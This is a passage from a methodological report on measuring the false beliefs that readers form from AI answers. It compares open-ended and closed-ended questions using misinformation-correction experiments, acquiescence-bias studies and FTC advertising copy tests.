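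The scoring further limits what the open-ended replies can show. A reply counted as correct if any condition in it matched a list compiled from four doctors' suggestions, and wrong conditions carried no penalty. This suits a test of whether people find the right diagnosis, but it leaves false beliefs out of the main result. After using a chatbot, only 38.7% of the conditions people named were on the doctors' list. The other 61.3% may include false beliefs, but not all of them are, because people named conditions they considered relevant, which can include ones they thought unlikely.

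The question also asked only for the names of conditions. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. A chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. If the second person concluded that rest would cure the headache, the data might show that they chose the wrong level of care and perhaps named a harmless condition, but not that they held this belief.

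A chatbot's effect on diagnosis may also depend on who uses it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those with access to a language model identified the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. This measure also doesn't distinguish wrong diagnoses the model suggested from those the student already had in mind.

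### Advice for a friend

Melumad and Yun concluded that people risk developing shallower knowledge when they learn from a language model's summary than when they search the web. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, the participants wrote up what they had learned as advice for a friend, and in some tests both groups received identical facts. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people rated the advice in one experiment without knowing where it came from. They found the advice based on language models less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

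Asking readers to advise a friend is a promising way to find out what conclusions they drew. A reader who believes that doctors recommend the air purifier has a good reason to tell a friend, but might answer "What did you learn?" with only the figure of 80%. However, asking for advice also encourages readers to leave out whatever a friend would not need. A false belief about how the trial worked might never come up, even if it was the reason for the advice.

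Ratings of helpfulness and trustworthiness do not show whether the advice is true. Someone who writes "Get this one, a trial showed that it prevents asthma attacks" sounds informed, and a rater who doesn't know the trial has no reason to give the advice a lower rating. To find the false belief, someone would have to check the claims in the advice against the facts.

The people who used a language model may also have known more than they wrote. Science News Explores reports that web searchers cared more about what they had learned. People who care less may put less effort into their advice, so the language model users could have been less likely to mention facts they knew. True/false items on the facts that both groups had received would help to show whether the language model users knew less or only wrote less.

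### What the two kinds of experiment can establish

The closed-ended experiments can link a change in a particular belief to a particular feature of the AI's text. Danry and colleagues could estimate how much an explanation adds to the effect of a wrong verdict because they assigned explanations at random and everyone answered the same question. Neither open-ended experiment produced such an estimate for any false belief. However, all three closed-ended experiments asked about claims that the AI text asserted, disputed or was written to settle. None measured how many readers infer something that the text leaves unsaid.

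In the open-ended experiments, people could report beliefs that no researcher had thought of. But Bean and colleagues compared the replies with a list of correct conditions, and the raters in Melumad and Yun's experiment judged the quality of the advice. An unexpected false belief could therefore affect the results only as a missing correct answer or a lower rating. An open-ended question helps to find such beliefs only if someone reads the replies for them. Researchers could still do this with the existing replies from both experiments.

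Two of the experiments asked the same people both types of question, but about different things. Bean and colleagues had people choose the level of care from fixed options and give the conditions in free text. Wu and colleagues measured belief with a slider and, at the end, asked people to describe which aspects of the AI's responses had influenced them. *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, an article on language models in higher education, describes another experiment that used both types of question. Students who had used ChatGPT did worse than a control group on a test with multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The reported result is academic performance, which can fall because students learned something false or because they learned less.

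To estimate how often readers hold a false belief but don't mention it, a researcher has to ask about the same belief with both an open-ended and a closed-ended question. For the purifier answer, the researcher would first ask readers what they took away and then show them the item about fewer asthma attacks. The order matters because readers who saw the item first could repeat it in their own words. The researcher would still need control items to separate unmentioned beliefs from false agreement.

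## Experiments that asked the same thing in both forms

Several experiments outside AI research have asked people about the same content in both open-ended and closed-ended form. The four closest to a test of AI answers are by Connor Desai and Reimers. They had people read a text, then randomly gave each person either an open-ended or a closed-ended questionnaire. The two forms gave conflicting results about whether correcting a mistake in the text had any effect.

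### A fire in a warehouse

The experiments concern the continued-influence effect, in which people keep reasoning from misinformation after reading a correction, even if they remember the correction. Participants read a fictional news report about a fire in a stationery warehouse, presented as 15 short messages that they could not go back to. The sixth message implied that oil paint and gas cylinders, carelessly stored in a closet, had contributed to the fire. The thirteenth message told some participants that the closet had been empty before the fire. Others never learned of the mistake, because their thirteenth message said instead that the injured firefighters had left hospital.

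Readers who blame the paint and gas are making an inference, as are readers who believe the purifier trial counted asthma attacks. But blaming the paint after reading the correction contradicts the text, whereas the belief about the trial only adds something the text didn't say. The experiments therefore apply most directly to AI systems that correct an earlier mistake.

Everyone then answered six questions that called for an inference, such as "Why did the fire spread so quickly?" In the free-text form, participants had to type at least 25 characters. A reply scored one point if it stated or strongly implied that the paint and gas had caused or contributed to the fire, so totals ran from 0 to 6. The reply "Because there were a lot of flammable things in the shop" scored nothing because it did not refer specifically to gas, paint, liquids or the closet.

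In the closed-ended form, participants had ten points per question to divide among four explanations. When the question was what could have caused the explosions, they could choose from:

- compressed gas cylinders, the explanation based on the misinformation;
- steel drums of liquid accelerant, which pointed to arson;
- volatile compounds in photocopiers, which were plausible but not in the report;
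- cooking equipment, which did not fit the report.

Each person's score was the total number of points they gave to the misinformation across all six questions, from 0 to 60. People could express doubt by dividing their points, which a true/false item doesn't allow, but they had no "don't know" option.

### Four experiments with conflicting results

All four experiments compared readers who got the correction with readers who didn't, and each also had a third group. In the first pair of experiments, the third group read the correction and then a message pointing to arson. In the second pair, the third group never saw the sixth message and read about the paint and gas only in the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" them had been empty.

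| Experiment | Form | People | Difference between the three groups | Share of the variation in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Free text | 78 | F = 10.73, p < .001 | 22% |
| First pair | Dividing points | 75 | F = 9.39, p < .001 | 21% |
| Second pair | Free text | 157 | F = 0.62, p = .54 | 1% |
| Second pair | Dividing points | 166 | F = 26.90, p < .001 | 25% |

F compares the differences between group averages with the differences among people in the same group. It is typically around 1 when the groups differ only by chance. The last column shows how much of the variation in scores is associated with a person's group.

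The first two rows look almost the same, but in free text, readers who got only the correction blamed the paint and gas significantly less than uncorrected readers did. When people divided points, this difference was not significant. In the second pair, the correction had a clear effect in the closed-ended form and none in free text. In all four experiments, many corrected readers still blamed the paint and gas.

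### Why the results might conflict

The two closed-ended results are easier to reconcile than they seem. Connor Desai and Reimers report a Bayes factor, which measures whether the data fit better with an effect or with no effect. For the simple correction in the first closed-ended experiment it was 1.02, so the data favoured neither. A real effect could easily be missed in groups of 33 and 22 people and then detected in groups of more than 50.

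The free-text results are harder to explain. The first experiment compared 53 people and found a Bayes factor of about 29 in favour of an effect. The second used the same coding rule to compare 104 people and found no significant effect. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that a correction has only a small effect on free-text answers, which small samples would detect inconsistently. If so, the first experiment probably overestimated the effect. The researchers also changed the software, lowered the pay and admitted British participants between the two pairs, so chance may not be the only reason the results differed.

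Chance is a weaker explanation for the gap between the two forms in the second pair. The interval for the share of variation in the free-text form runs from 0 to 5%, far below the 25% in the closed-ended form. But the two forms were analysed as separate experiments, without a direct test of whether the form changed the effect of the correction.

Strict coding could have hidden part of an effect. An uncorrected reader who blames the paint but writes about "flammable things" scores zero, which makes the groups look more alike, as a low mention probability also does. If a correction lowered the share of readers who blame the paint from 60% to 40%, then with the error rates from the earlier purifier example, mentions would fall from 15% to 10% and agreement with a true/false item from 66% to 54%. With 52 people per group and a single question, these differences are about 0.8 and 1.3 times their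 standard errors. Free text would therefore be somewhat less sensitive, but by far too little to explain the gap between F values of 0.62 and 26.90. The same strict rule also did not hide the effect in the first pair.

The response options may have contributed more. A corrected reader who sees photocopiers and steel drums on the list can assign points to them, while someone with an empty text box has to think of another cause or fall back on the one in the report. This would make a correction look more effective in the closed-ended form. The familiarity of repeated misinformation would have the opposite effect, and Connor Desai and Reimers add that some readers may have picked the only explanation they recognised from the report. The options probably explain some of the gap in the second pair, but nobody has tested this by changing only the options.

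People can often miss a correct answer even when it is listed among the options. In the first closed-ended experiment, a factual question asked what had been in the closet before the fire and gave four options. Among participants who had read no correction, 86% chose paint and gas cylinders, which was correct given what they had read. Among those who had read the correction, only about a quarter chose the correct answer, that the closet had been empty. Some may have forgotten the correction, and others may have chosen the more familiar option.

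### Mentioning a claim without believing it

The third group in the second pair had read about the paint and gas only in a message that said they weren't there. They still referred to the paint and gas about as often as readers who had read the misinformation and then the correction. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that people search their memory for possible causes and retrieve the paint and gas without the information that ruled them out.

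This is a problem for the simple error model, which assumes that nobody states a claim without believing it. Some of these readers may have ended up with a false belief, but others may only have listed a possibility, since some of the questions asked what "could have" happened.

It also affects the choice of control group for the purifier answer. Readers who see the control version, about a sealed-chamber test "that did not measure asthma", may mention asthma and the test together because the wording does. If coders counted every such reply as a false belief, they would underestimate how much the original wording misled people. A take-away question should produce fewer of these replies than a request for possible causes, but coders still need to separate replies that say "the test measured asthma" from those that only mention the topic.

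### Time, effort and dropout

The free-text form took longer to complete, with a median time of 11 minutes against 9 for the closed-ended form in the first pair of experiments, and 16 against 13 in the second. Researchers also had to code the free-text replies by hand. Most participants made a reasonable effort, and their answers to the inference questions averaged about 69 characters in the first free-text experiment and 81 in the second.

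Of the 375 people who started the second pair, 52 did not finish. About 41% of these dropouts left before being assigned to a group. Another 27% left during the first block of free-text questions, compared with 14% at the first block of closed-ended ones. A further 16% completed the closed-ended questions but quit when they had to type answers to two final questions, although a progress bar showed that they were nearly done.

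Each of these percentages represents only a few people, but such dropout can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable, for example if people who find writing difficult leave one group more often than the other. A study of AI answers could also lose many readers who have low literacy or use phones, and these readers may misread answers more often than others.

Free text makes careless participants easier to spot. Connor Desai and Reimers excluded four people who wrote nonsense, such as a remark about a film company, whereas a careless click on a closed-ended question looks like any other response.

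The wording of an open-ended question can also keep people from reporting what they know. When asked about the correction, only a little over half of the participants reported it. In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same report, 95% of those who got a simple correction reported it, as did 75% of those who also got another explanation. Connor Desai and Reimers think many of their participants remembered the correction but did not realise that the question was about it. In unpublished work, they found that labelling the message "Correction:" made people much more likely to report it.

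### Explaining a vaccine trial to a friend

Scores out of 6 and 60 can't show which form finds more false beliefs. A South African study used a common standard, though it measured understanding instead of error. According to aidsmap's *HIV vaccine trials*, Lindegger and colleagues (2006) assessed 59 people, most of them potential trial volunteers. All had received information about seven topics, including placebos and the right to withdraw. The researchers used four methods to judge whether each person understood enough to give informed consent.

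| Method | Understanding good enough overall |
|---|---|
| Rating one's own understanding | 86% |
| Three true/false statements per topic | 82% |
| Explaining the topic as if to a friend | 69% |
| Saying what would or should happen in an invented scenario | 67% |

The closed-ended checklist made people look better informed than their own explanations did, probably in part because some guessed correctly. Someone who guesses has a one in eight chance of getting three true/false statements right, and an even chance of getting at least two right. Explanations can make people look less informed than they are, because someone may understand placebos but describe them badly or leave something out. The true share of people who understood placebos may therefore lie between 69% and 82%, though both figures also depend on what the researchers counted as good enough for each method.

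Some people stated false beliefs, so poor explanations can't account for all of the difference between the two forms. One participant passed the checklist on placebos and then said of the placebo and the vaccine that "both protect". Vaccination can cause a false positive result on a later HIV test. Another participant passed the checklist on this topic but explained such a result by saying that the woman "was not faithful". A person who believed either of these things could have agreed to a trial without understanding its risks.

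These misunderstandings are the best evidence in this section for asking readers of AI answers to explain things in their own words, because few researchers would think to put "The placebo also protects against HIV" on a checklist. The study doesn't show how many such beliefs the explanations missed. *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding* (Lindegger et al., 2012) again found that closed-ended questions seemed to inflate understanding, and it recommends a test that combines them with open-ended ones.

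### Easy and difficult response options

Political scientists have long argued over similar gaps in tests of knowledge. Gibson and Caldeira (2009), in *Knowing the Supreme Court?*, argued that much of what researchers believed about public ignorance of the US Supreme Court came from flawed measures. In their experiment, 46% of people picked John Roberts as chief justice from a list of three names, 39 percentage points more than answered an open-ended question about him correctly.

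Bullock and Rader (2021) point out in *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* that the two groups got different questions. People in the open-ended group saw the name and had to state the job, while the others saw the job and had to choose the name. The 39 points therefore reflect both the form of the question and the difference in what it asked for.

Estimates of knowledge from open-ended questions also depend on how strictly researchers code the answers. When a national survey in 2000 asked about William Rehnquist, then chief justice, 8% of people gave an answer that included "chief justice" and either "Supreme Court" or "United States". Bullock and Rader judged the answers of another 25% to be nearly correct. Counting those answers as correct raises the share who knew his position from 8% to 33%.

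In their own experiment, Bullock and Rader kept the question wording the same and randomly varied whether the questions were open-ended or closed-ended. They analysed answers from 1,961 US adults. Some wrote their own answers, while others chose from three or five options plus "don't know". The wrong options were either easy to rule out, such as names that had never been prominent, or hard to rule out, such as other well-known justices.

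People were right only 6 percentage points more often in the closed-ended form than in the open-ended form when it had five options and difficult wrong answers, but 35 points more often when it had three options and easy wrong answers. The choice of options therefore made a bigger difference than the choice between an open-ended question and a difficult closed-ended one. Using the gap from one of these studies to correct results from a study of AI answers would be a mistake.

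The same applies when the researcher is looking for errors. Suppose readers of the purifier answer have to choose what the trial measured, and "asthma attacks" is one of the options. If the others are "electricity use" and "noise", many unsure readers will choose asthma attacks. Fewer will choose it if "particles in a sealed chamber" is also on the list, but that option reveals the fact the answer left out.

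A list of opinions has no correct option that it must include, so it is harder to tell what is missing. *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments* (Singer and Couper, 2017) describes an experiment by Schuman and Presser (1979) on how closely people's own answers about which aspects of work are important matched the options researchers had written beforehand. For Schuman and Presser, the two main uses of open-ended questions were to make sure the list of options is complete and to avoid bias. A list of false beliefs left by AI answers can also be incomplete.

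### Agreeing with a statement and with its opposite

True/false items don't need a set of wrong options, but they are open to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Hill and Roberts (2023, corrected in 2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured this bias by randomly giving people either a statement or its opposite, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" or "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". Without the bias, the share who call the first statement true should equal the share who call the second one false.

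Hill and Roberts tested 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. For all but one, more people appeared to hold the belief when they could express it by agreeing with a statement than when they had to reject the opposite statement. For example, 64% endorsed the statement that the FBI director had told Congress about new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election, but only 22% rejected the opposite statement. A researcher who used just one version could conclude that most people believed this or that few did, depending on the version.

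Hill and Roberts suggest randomly using both versions and combining the results, in the simplest case by taking the average, here 43%. They assume that agreement bias raises the first figure as much as it lowers the second, but acknowledge that they have not tested this.

The assumption is doubtful for rare beliefs. Suppose nobody holds the false belief, but 20% of readers call every statement true and the rest answer according to what they believe. Then 20% endorse the false statement and nobody rejects its opposite. The average of the two is 10% instead of zero, because the method counts each reader who always agrees as half a believer.

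A control group removes this error if the same share of people in each group always agree. If the shares differ, using both versions still reduces the error. Suppose 10% of each group hold the belief, but 30% of one group and 20% of the other always agree. A single true/false item then shows a false difference of 9 points (37% against 28%), while averaging the two versions reduces it to 4 points.

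For the purifier answer, the two versions could be "The trial measured asthma attacks" and "The trial did not measure asthma attacks". The pair "The trial found fewer asthma attacks" and "The trial did not find fewer asthma attacks" would work less well. The second statement is true, but it suggests that the trial measured attacks, so a reader who wrongly believes that it did could still agree with the statement.

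### Poor answers from online panels

The size of agreement bias also depends on who answers. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) repeated part of the study in August 2025 with 2,193 people on the original survey platform and 3,036 on a higher-quality panel. The average gap between the two versions of a statement, counting "not sure" as half agreement, was 14.7 percentage points in the original data, 11.7 in the repeat on the same platform and 4.9 on the higher-quality panel.

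Cruz and colleagues started with an odd result about education. The original analysis had treated −3105, a code for "none of the above", as a real value for the education of 14 people. After the correction, agreement bias was strongest among people who reported more education, the opposite of the published finding and of decades of earlier research. The pattern appeared again on the original platform but not on the better panel. Cruz and colleagues conclude that it came from inattentive and fraudulent participants, some of whom probably claimed postgraduate degrees they did not have.

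On the original platform, a weaker version of the pattern remained even among people who had passed every attention check. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) also reports that trap questions and an automated screening service improved the data only somewhat. Matching participants to voter records slightly increased the error, because it mostly removed genuine participants who had declined to give a name or address.

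Cruz and colleagues also randomly varied whether people could answer "not sure". On the better panel, the gap between the two versions of a statement seemed largest when this option was available. This is surprising, because the option should reduce guessing. Perhaps some people hesitate to call a statement false and choose "not sure" instead, but don't hesitate to call one true. A "not sure" option can still be useful, but it doesn't replace testing both versions of a statement.

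### When the form changes the comparison

The evidence is mixed on whether open-ended and closed-ended questions differ only in how many false beliefs they record. If so, researchers could use either form to decide which of two AI answers misleads more people.

In *Citizen Knowledge and the U.S. Supreme Court*, Lippert, Wedeking and Black asked 213 students which jobs four public figures held, and randomly varied both the form of the question and whether students saw a picture. The chance of a correct answer was higher with multiple choice than in the open-ended form, at 83% against 69% without a picture and 83% against 71% with one. The picture made no clear difference in either form. This is only weak evidence that the two forms lead to the same conclusion, because there was no clear effect that one of them could have failed to detect.

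Agreement bias can change the size of a difference between groups. Hill and Roberts found that, among a set of widely reported fake news stories, people were more likely to believe those that suited their political views. This relationship was 45% weaker when people had to express belief by rejecting an opposite statement instead of agreeing with the original. The direction stayed the same, but a researcher who used only the original statements might have overestimated how much politics mattered.

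The fire experiments provide the strongest evidence that the form of a question can affect a study's conclusion. In the second pair, the free-text data showed no sign that the correction worked, while the closed-ended data showed a large effect. Neither form made the correction look clearly harmful. The first pair showed a different pattern, so the experiments do not establish that one form consistently favours corrected texts.

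When comparing two versions of an AI answer, finding a clear difference in the same direction in both free-text responses and true/false items would be much stronger evidence than finding it in only one. If only the true/false items show a difference, testing the opposite statements would help rule out agreement bias, but not the possibility that readers formed the belief when they saw the question.

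Even a confident answer may not reflect a lasting belief. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2023) found that people who said they were 100% certain of falsehoods about topics such as climate change and vaccine side effects often answered differently when asked again later. A reader who is certain today that the purifier trial counted asthma attacks may be less certain next month, when deciding whether to buy a purifier.

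## Advertising tests for claims that were implied but not stated

For decades, US advertising regulators have had to measure what consumers infer from advertisements. When the FTC accuses a company of implying something false, the company can reply that its advertisement never said it. The dispute is then about what consumers understood the advertisement to claim. Leibowitz's *Opinion of the Commission*, a unanimous FTC ruling against Telebrands, lists the outside evidence the FTC considers when an advertisement's text and images do not settle the question. This evidence often includes a copy test, a survey in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask them about it.

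A researcher designing a copy test for a lawsuit has an advantage over one studying an AI answer, because the complaint lists the disputed claims that need testing.

### From general questions to specific ones

Copy tests generally use a funnel questionnaire, which starts with general open-ended questions and narrows to specific closed-ended ones. Andrews and Maronick, in *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation*, describe this format and the reasons judges have given for accepting or discounting particular tests. Both had worked for the FTC. For the purifier answer, a funnel could have four steps:

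1. "What did the answer say or suggest about this purifier?", followed by "Anything else?" until the reader has nothing to add.
2. "Did or didn't the answer say or suggest anything about a trial?", with the options yes, no and don't know.
3. For those who say yes, "What did it say or suggest about the trial?", again in their own words.
4. True/false items in random order, such as "The trial found fewer asthma attacks", with a "don't know" option.

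The order keeps the researcher's wording out of the first reply, but the earlier questions can still affect the true/false answers. By then, readers have answered several questions about the trial and may have formed a new opinion about it.

The second step is a filter question that lets people who did not notice the trial skip the detailed questions, where they might only guess. But it can also remove someone who holds the false belief and misunderstands the filter. Researchers should include everyone they filter out in their percentages. The version of the answer people saw can affect who passes the filter, so comparing only those who passed could undo the benefit of randomly assigning people to groups.

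Copy tests can include control items, a control advertisement shown to a separate group instead of the original, or both. Andrews and Maronick write that a control item should concern something people associate with the product. For the purifier, "The trial found that the purifier uses little electricity" would be a better control item than a statement about its effect on eyesight.

### A savings claim of "up to 47%"

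Hastak and Murphy (2012), in *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim*, carried out a study of this kind for the FTC. Interviewers questioned 360 homeowners in shopping malls in five US towns and cities. Each person saw one of three versions of a real advertisement for replacement windows. In the first, the windows were "proven to save up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. The second left out the words "up to". The third kept them and added a box stating that the average owner saves about 25%.

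The interviewers took the advertisement away before asking any questions and told people to say so if they didn't know an answer. They first asked for the product and brand, and dropped the 16 people who could not identify them even with help. The other 344 then said in their own words what the advertisement said or suggested. Two filter questions about savings followed, and the people who remained were asked what the advertisement had suggested about the size of the savings. Anyone who answered "47%" or "up to 47%" then answered a closed-ended question about how many users, based on the advertisement, could expect to save about 47%. The options ranged from "none" to "all", plus "don't know or not sure".

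| | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%" and the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| First open-ended question: 47%, without "up to" | 36.0% | 47.8% | 27.0% |
| First open-ended question: "up to 47%" | 21.9% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Open-ended question about the size of the savings: 47%, without "up to" | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Closed-ended item: the advertisement implied that half or more of users would save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
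| Personal opinion: half or more of users would save about 47% | 43.0% | 45.2% | 42.6% |

All percentages are shares of the 114 or 115 people in each group, including those the filters removed.

Removing "up to" from the advertisement had no significant effect on answers to either the open-ended or the closed-ended question, but the differences went in opposite directions. On the open-ended question about the size of the savings, people whose version lacked "up to" were 12.7 percentage points more likely to report 47% without the qualifier. That difference is about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance. On the closed-ended question, they were 7.3 points less likely to think the advertisement implied that half or more of users would save 47%. The closed-ended result makes it unlikely that "up to" lowered the share who thought this by more than about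 6 points.

People can repeat a qualifier without taking it into account. In the group that saw the box, 46.1% chose "about half" or more on the closed-ended item, but only 36.5% had just reported 47% without "up to". So at least 11 people had said "up to 47%" and still thought the advertisement implied that half or more of users would save about 47%. A researcher who counted "up to 47%" as correct understanding would have missed these people.

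However, the closed-ended item may have made the stronger reading look more common than it was. The question mentioned 47%, and four of the seven options other than "don't know" counted as "half or more". Someone choosing at random among the seven would pick one of these four 57% of the time. In the "up to" group, at least 67% of the people asked chose one of them, which is higher than the random rate, but not by a wide margin.

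The box giving the average as 25% barely changed what people thought the advertisement implied about how many users would save 47%. In the group that saw the box, 21.7% thought the advertisement implied that all or almost all users would save this much, but only 13.0% believed it themselves. But when people estimated the average savings, 26.1% of this group gave a figure between 45% and 50%, compared with 40.4% of those who saw "up to 47%" without the box. The mean estimates were almost identical, at 36.2% with the box and 37.1% without it, so a researcher who looked only at the means would have concluded that the box had no effect.

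### The last four statements

At the end of the interview, people judged four statements about the windows as true or not true, or said they didn't know. Hastak and Murphy were interested in the statement that the company had done tests to support its savings claim, which 60.8% said they believed. The two control statements were that the windows came with free installation, which 20.1% believed, and that they were burglar-proof, which 9.9% believed. The fourth statement, about a limited-time offer, helped disguise the study's purpose.

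Hastak and Murphy subtracted the average of the two control items, 15.0%, and concluded that 45.8% believed the company had done tests. Under the error model described earlier, this subtracts too much, because only people without the belief can agree falsely. If the false agreement rate is 15% and 90% of believers agree, the share of believers is 45.8 / 75, or 61%. If all believers agree, it is 54%.

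A more serious problem could make even 45.8% too high. Many people may assume that any window company has tested its product, while few assume that ordinary windows are burglar-proof. The control items would then be less plausible than the statement about tests, and the false agreement rate for that statement would be higher than 15%. Agreement also counts as a false belief only if the company had done no such tests.

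The study needed a version of the ad without any savings claim. All three versions used the word "proven" and promised savings of 47%, so the study can't show how many people would have believed in the tests without those words. It also can't show how much the claim changed opinions about savings. If, for example, 20% of people who saw no savings claim also thought that half or more of users would save about 47%, the claim would account for only 23 of the 43 percentage points in the "up to" group. To measure this, the researchers would have had to let people who saw no claim skip the filters, which would otherwise have removed most of them before the key question.

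The study is much better evidence about the qualifier and the box, since each of these differed between randomly assigned groups.

### "Low" sodium and "lower" sodium

Sometimes the dispute is over two readings that differ by one word. In 1991 the FTC accused Stouffer Foods of implying that its Lean Cuisine frozen meals were low in sodium. The ads said that each meal had "always less than 1 gram of sodium", although food makers usually measure sodium in milligrams. Stouffer replied that it had claimed only reduced sodium, not low sodium.

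According to Andrews and Maronick, the free-text answers in the FTC's copy test were the most important evidence on this point. Between 43% and 60% of people volunteered that the meals were low in sodium, while only 5–14% described them as having less, lower or reduced sodium. A true/false item stating that the meals were "low in sodium" could not have distinguished these two readings as well, because someone who had understood "lower" might still have agreed with it.

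Open-ended answers can also be ambiguous, because people often use "low" loosely. Murphy, Hoppock and Rusk (1998) tried to resolve this ambiguity in *Generic Copy Test of Food Health Claims in Advertising*, an FTC staff study that used invented products. One advertisement said that a brand of sliced turkey had less than half the sodium of other leading brands, which did not make it a low-sodium food by official standards. About 30% of the roughly 60 people who saw this advertisement volunteered that the turkey was low in sodium, and almost half described its sodium only in relative terms. When later asked a closed-ended question with a five-point scale, about 40% chose "low in sodium".

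To find out what people meant, Murphy and colleagues asked them to compare the turkey with another product labelled "low sodium". The interviewers had trouble with this question, but the answers were consistent with a substantial minority thinking the turkey was truly low in sodium.

The open-ended and closed-ended questions gave similar results here. If everyone who chose "low" on the scale believed it, and everyone who volunteered it was among them, the mention probability was about 0.75, compared with only 0.25 in the purifier example. A high value makes sense for the turkey because sodium was the main subject of the advertisement. The value would probably be much lower for a belief that readers form in passing, such as a belief about what a trial measured.

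The same study also shows that true numbers can mislead. When other advertisements, for a soup high in sodium and a cheese high in saturated fat, gave the amounts in metric units and as a percentage of the recommended daily value, about 40% of people concluded that the product was low or somewhat low in the nutrient. When the cheese advertisement instead said that the cheese was high in saturated fat and warned about the health risk, about 5% concluded this. An AI answer that gives a correct figure in milligrams could easily leave the same kind of false belief.

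When the advertisements didn't mention sodium or saturated fat, only a third to a half of people were willing to rate the amounts. Their average ratings were between "somewhat low" and "neither high nor low", which was far too low.

### What to compare the advertisement with

The disputed claim in the FTC's Stouffer test was about sodium. The control item replaced sodium with sugar, which a healthy meal could also plausibly be low in, and the Commission accepted it. Andrews and Maronick report that the FTC is more sceptical of control items people closely connect with the claim, such as cholesterol when the claim is about fat. If people infer one from the other, the advertisement caused some of the agreement with the control item, and subtracting that agreement removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

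The FTC's test had no control advertisement. Stouffer argued that people might already have believed that Lean Cuisine was low in sodium. The judge pointed to testimony that consumers thought its sodium content was high. If so, their earlier beliefs would have made them less likely to see a low-sodium claim in the advertisement. Stouffer's own test did have a control advertisement, with the disputed claims removed, but it still promoted healthy eating and was likely to suggest low sodium. The judge called it "a control that assured the outcome". If a control advertisement still implies the disputed claim, even a very misleading original can appear harmless in comparison.

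An earlier case, against Thompson Medical, concerned the claim that a pain-relief product called Aspercreme contained aspirin. People saw an advertisement for either Aspercreme or a competing product, Mobisyl, then answered an open-ended question. Aspirin was listed as an ingredient in 17% of the replies about Aspercreme and 1% of those about Mobisyl. This makes it hard to argue that people simply expect aspirin in such products. But the products had different names and different advertisements, so the 16-point difference does not show how many people would have inferred aspirin from the name "Aspercreme" alone.

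Kraft's disputed advertisements for its cheese slices had reached 95% of the US population an average of nine times in 1985. A control group shown no advertisement would mostly have seen the campaign before, so the researchers used a different Kraft advertisement as the control. Between 47% and 74% of people took the disputed claims from the original advertisements, compared with 0–30% for the control, a difference of at least 17 percentage points. Some people in the control group may have remembered the disputed campaign, which would make the measured difference too small.

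Most people have not seen an AI answer written for one user, so a control group that sees no answer is easier to find. Such a group still has the disadvantages described earlier in the report.

### The Ab Force belt

Telebrands sold more than 700,000 units of the Ab Force and its accessories. The Ab Force is a belt that uses electrical pulses to make the abdominal muscles contract. The FTC alleged that the advertisements implied that the belt causes weight loss, produces well-defined muscles, and can replace exercise. Telebrands agreed that these claims were false but denied that its advertisements had made them. The case therefore depended almost entirely on what consumers had understood the advertisements to claim.

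Michael Mazis, a marketing professor and the FTC staff's expert, designed a copy test of the most widely shown television commercial. The control commercial left out the references to other companies' belts and the images of a woman in a bikini, a man doing abdominal exercises and some of the models wearing the belt. It added the words "Ab Force for a relaxing massage" but kept the product's name and other images of people wearing the belt.

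*Complaint Counsel's Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Vecellio, Gross and colleagues), the FTC staff's account of the evidence, gives results for 389 people. After people had identified the brand, the first open-ended question was "What did the commercial say, show, or imply about Ab Force?" Of those who saw the original commercial, 22.3% mentioned muscles, weight, inches around the waist or a better physique, compared with 11.9% of the control group.

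After a filter question about appearance, fitness and health, people judged whether the commercial had made or implied each of eight statements. Three were control items about stomach ulcers, nausea and blood pressure. No more than 5.0% of those who saw the original commercial said yes to any of them. The table gives the results for the other five, corrected in two ways.

| Using Ab Force ... | Saw the original | Control group | After subtracting the control group | After subtracting 5% for the control items |
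|---|---|---|---|---|
| results in well-defined abdominal muscles | 65.4% | 48.1% | 17.3% | 60.4% |
| causes users to lose inches around the waist | 58.1% | 42.4% | 15.7% | 53.1% |
| causes users to lose weight | 43.0% | 28.1% | 14.9% | 38.0% |
| is an effective alternative to regular exercise | 39.1% | 28.6% | 10.5% | 34.1% |
| removes fat deposits | 22.9% | 19.0% | 3.9% | 17.9% |

The Commission reported both corrections, although they differ enormously. For the claim about muscles, one leaves 17.3% and the other 60.4%.

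The control items show that people did not say yes to everything. But hardly anyone would expect an exercise belt to treat ulcers, so these items can't show how many people would guess that something called Ab Force builds muscles. The control group's answers reflect such guesses, as well as earlier beliefs about similar belts, but that group also saw the name and some of the models, which probably conveyed part of the disputed message. The effect of the whole commercial is therefore likely to be larger than 17.3 points, while the 60.4% probably includes many people who would have given the same answer without seeing the commercial.

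Subtracting the control group's rates also brings the closed-ended and open-ended results closer together. Among people who saw the original commercial, 65.4% agreed with the statement about muscles, almost three times the 22.3% who mentioned any of the benefits in free text. After subtraction, the figures were 17.3 and 10.4 percentage points. This comparison is rough because the free-text category combined several claims.

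### The dispute over leading questions

Telebrands objected that both the open-ended and the closed-ended questions were leading. Its expert, Jacob Jacoby, pointed out that the questionnaire used the name "Ab Force" 16 times. He thought the name might have acted as a "demand characteristic", a cue that suggests to participants what answer the researcher expects.

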